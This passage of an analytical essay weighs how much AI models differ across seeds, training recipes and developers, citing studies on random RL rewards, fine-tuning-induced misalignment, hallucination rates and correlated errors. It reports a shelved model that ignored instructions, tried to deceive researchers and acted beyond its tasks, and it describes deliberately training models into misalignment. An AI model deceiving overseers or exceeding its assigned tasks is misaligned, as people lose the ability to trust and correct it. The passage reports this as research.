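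Other researchers had suggested that random rewards work on Qwen because the test problems were in its training data, and there is some evidence for this. Given the first 60 percent of a problem from the mathematics test, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Llama. But neither model could do this for any of the logic puzzles, and random rewards still improved both models on them. Wu and colleagues think the main factor is whether a base model can already solve the problems given several attempts. If it can, RL only has to make an existing skill more reliable, and even a poor reward may be enough.

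The random-reward results call for some caution because this kind of training can depend heavily on the seed. In the OLMo-2 experiment by Mao and colleagues, random rewards produced large gains in some runs and hardly any in others. The results from rewarding correct answers are a safer guide to how much base models differ. They suggest that two companies using the same RL method could still produce very different models, especially on tasks that only one of the base models had partly learned.

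### Small changes in the training data

Recipes can also differ in details that few people would expect to affect a model's character. In a study of which questions bring out emergent misalignment, Li and colleagues reformatted harmful training examples while keeping their content. For instance, they turned a wrong answer about who can donate blood into a short computer program that gave the same answer. Across the models and datasets they tested, the code examples produced 52.5 percent less misalignment on average than the same content written as advice.

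Their explanation is that the test questions mostly ask for advice or opinions, so the base model represents them as more similar to advice than to code. A code-trained model might still misbehave more on questions that resemble code, so a low score on ordinary questions doesn't show that the training was harmless.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that the length of answers can matter as well. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice until it became misaligned, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. In the first results, 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model stayed well behaved even during the second round of risky advice.

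Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could make the model misaligned again. A developer who relied on the first result would have thought that a small amount of good data gives lasting protection.

Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and Rao and colleagues tested only one model, so the effects may be smaller or larger in RL. The results still make it risky to assume that two companies with similar aims and data will get similar models. If format alone can halve the rate of misalignment, differences in training recipe could cause large variance even among developers who agree on what their models should learn.

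### Habits of the leading models

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual knowledge and lets a model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. The rate ranges from 0 percent for a model that always admits ignorance to 100 percent for one that always guesses wrong.

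Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 percent and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11 percent. In the firm's other results that fall, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 59 percent. The models ran at different effort settings, which may account for some of the gap. Seeds are unlikely to explain much of it, since a difference of 40 to 50 points is far larger than nearly all the differences between repeated runs described so far.

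Two models can also reach similar overall scores with opposite habits. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If *a* is the share of questions a model gets right and *h* is its hallucination rate, then

$$\text{net score} = 100\,\big[a - h(1-a)\big]$$

Carbon's net score was 54 and that of Opus 5.5 was 48. Together with their hallucination rates, these scores imply that Opus 5.5 answered about 65 percent of questions correctly and Carbon about 59 percent. Carbon still scored higher because it more often declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

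However, a company's models can change quickly on this trait, which can make its name a poor guide to its next model. Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, had a rate of 88 percent on the original version of the test. The questions have changed since then, but the drop to 11 percent is larger than the widest gap among the four recent models.

OpenAI's recent models have also differed from one another in alignment. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour.

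Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that in internal tests GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The three Astra models came from one company within a few months, so the differences among them count towards the variance due to recipe and seed, not developer.

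Companies also change their training methods in response to problems. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training. It also delayed some larger RL runs for later versions of Astra until it had set stricter requirements for them. While investigating its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common across successive models, which it tentatively credits to changes in the tasks used for RL and alignment training. These changes give some hope that developers can move a cluster in a good direction, but they also make measurements of last year's models out of date.

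### Where models from different developers agree

One reason to expect models from different companies to become more alike is that models that predicted the same body of text perfectly would all assign the same probabilities to every token. Fehlauer and colleagues make this point in their study of pretraining seeds, in which larger models slowly became more alike again late in training.

The agreement was uneven. By the end of training, models with different seeds made fairly similar predictions for common words and for grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but less similar predictions for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare words, their predictions were less similar than at the start of training, when every model gave all words about the same probability. So predictions are most similar where the data contain many examples. If the same is true of behaviour, models may differ most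 in unusual situations, where a bad disposition could do the most damage.

The models were tiny by current standards, with 14 to 410 million parameters, and they all trained on the same data. The trend with size suggests that much larger models may agree more, but differences in data between companies would reduce agreement.

Finished models also give many of the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the average for pairs drawn from 349 models was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

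After adjusting for accuracy, having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on the first set. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised agreement by more than 5 points. More accurate models therefore tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with shared training, because a misleading question or a faulty answer key would cause any capable model to be marked wrong.

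Shared errors make a second company's model a weaker safeguard than it seems. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded another, it overestimated the accuracy of less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. They also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the rankings had been independent.

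Similarity in open-ended writing is harder to measure. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a product description. They converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the vectors' directions matched. A score of 1 means the same direction, and a score near 0 means the responses have little in common. The average score for different pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in China and the United States, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

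Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers need a better baseline. Responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.11, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and format. They therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas. Half of these pairs still had a similarity above about 0.7, close to the low end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

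Some of the effect remained, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and about 80 percent of the responses compared it to a river. But time drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics they tried. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also think of rivers, so it is unclear how unusual this agreement is.

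Developers' models may resemble each other because companies collect much of the same text from the web. Another possible cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model. AI-written text also ends up on the web, where companies can unintentionally collect it as training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and synthetic text may explain their results, but they could not test this because companies keep their training details private. Distillation could make models safer if the copied model behaves well, but it could also spread one company's mistakes to others.

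Most of this agreement concerns what models know and how they write, while the evidence of difference mostly concerns what they do, such as whether they guess, cheat or deceive. These findings are compatible because two models could choose the same wrong answer whenever both answer, even if one guesses constantly and the other usually declines. A multiple-choice test that made every model pick an option would miss that difference.

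### How long will today's recipes last?

All of these comparisons involve language models, and future AI may work differently. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in a 2023 reply to an optimistic essay by Pope and Belrose. He expects powerful AI to come from methods closer to those of the human brain. One such method is a form of RL in which a system learns a model of the world, plans with it, and has separate parts for choosing actions and judging how well things are going.

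Byrnes says such a system would differ from a language model in several ways. A pretrained language model imitates people automatically, because its output is its prediction of what comes next. People imitate others only when they want to, and what they want depends on past rewards. A brain also keeps expectations separate from desires, a distinction that is not clear in a pretrained language model.

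The third difference is that a brain learns while it works on a problem, whereas a language model's parameters stay fixed while it works on an answer. Someone who spends ten minutes on a hard scientific question uses what they learned in the first five minutes during the next five, and their brain is permanently changed. Byrnes points out that learning this way makes tests of a brain-like system less useful, since reading a newspaper could make it slightly different from the system the developers tested.

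This would also change what run-to-run variance means. If a system kept learning after its release, the kind of mind it had would no longer be fixed when training ended. Two copies of one model could become different because they had different experiences, and agreement between seeds at release might be weak evidence of what they would be like a year later.

Byrnes considers evidence about language models worthless for predicting such systems, much as the properties of one algorithm need not hold for an unrelated one. That seems too strong if the new systems still learn mainly from human text, because they might share some of the knowledge and errors of today's models. Byrnes also accepts that many of the optimistic arguments would be plausible if powerful AI is trained much like current language models, as would some of the pessimistic ones. Three years later, the most capable public systems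 are still language models, which somewhat supports Pope and Belrose's assumption, but they are already trained with more RL than Pope assumed.

A forecaster can include this uncertainty in the variance. Let *w* be the chance that the next important system comes from today's kind of training, *V*<sub>now</sub> and *V*<sub>new</sub> the variances under current and new methods, and Δ the distance between their averages. Then

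$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = wV_{\text{now}} + (1-w)V_{\text{new}} + w(1-w)\Delta^2$$

Suppose both variances are 117, as in the invented example, the averages are 30 points apart, and there is a one-in-five chance of a new method. The total variance is then 117 + 0.16 × 900, or 261. A fairly small chance of a new method would more than double the variance, and more runs with today's recipes would not reduce the increase.
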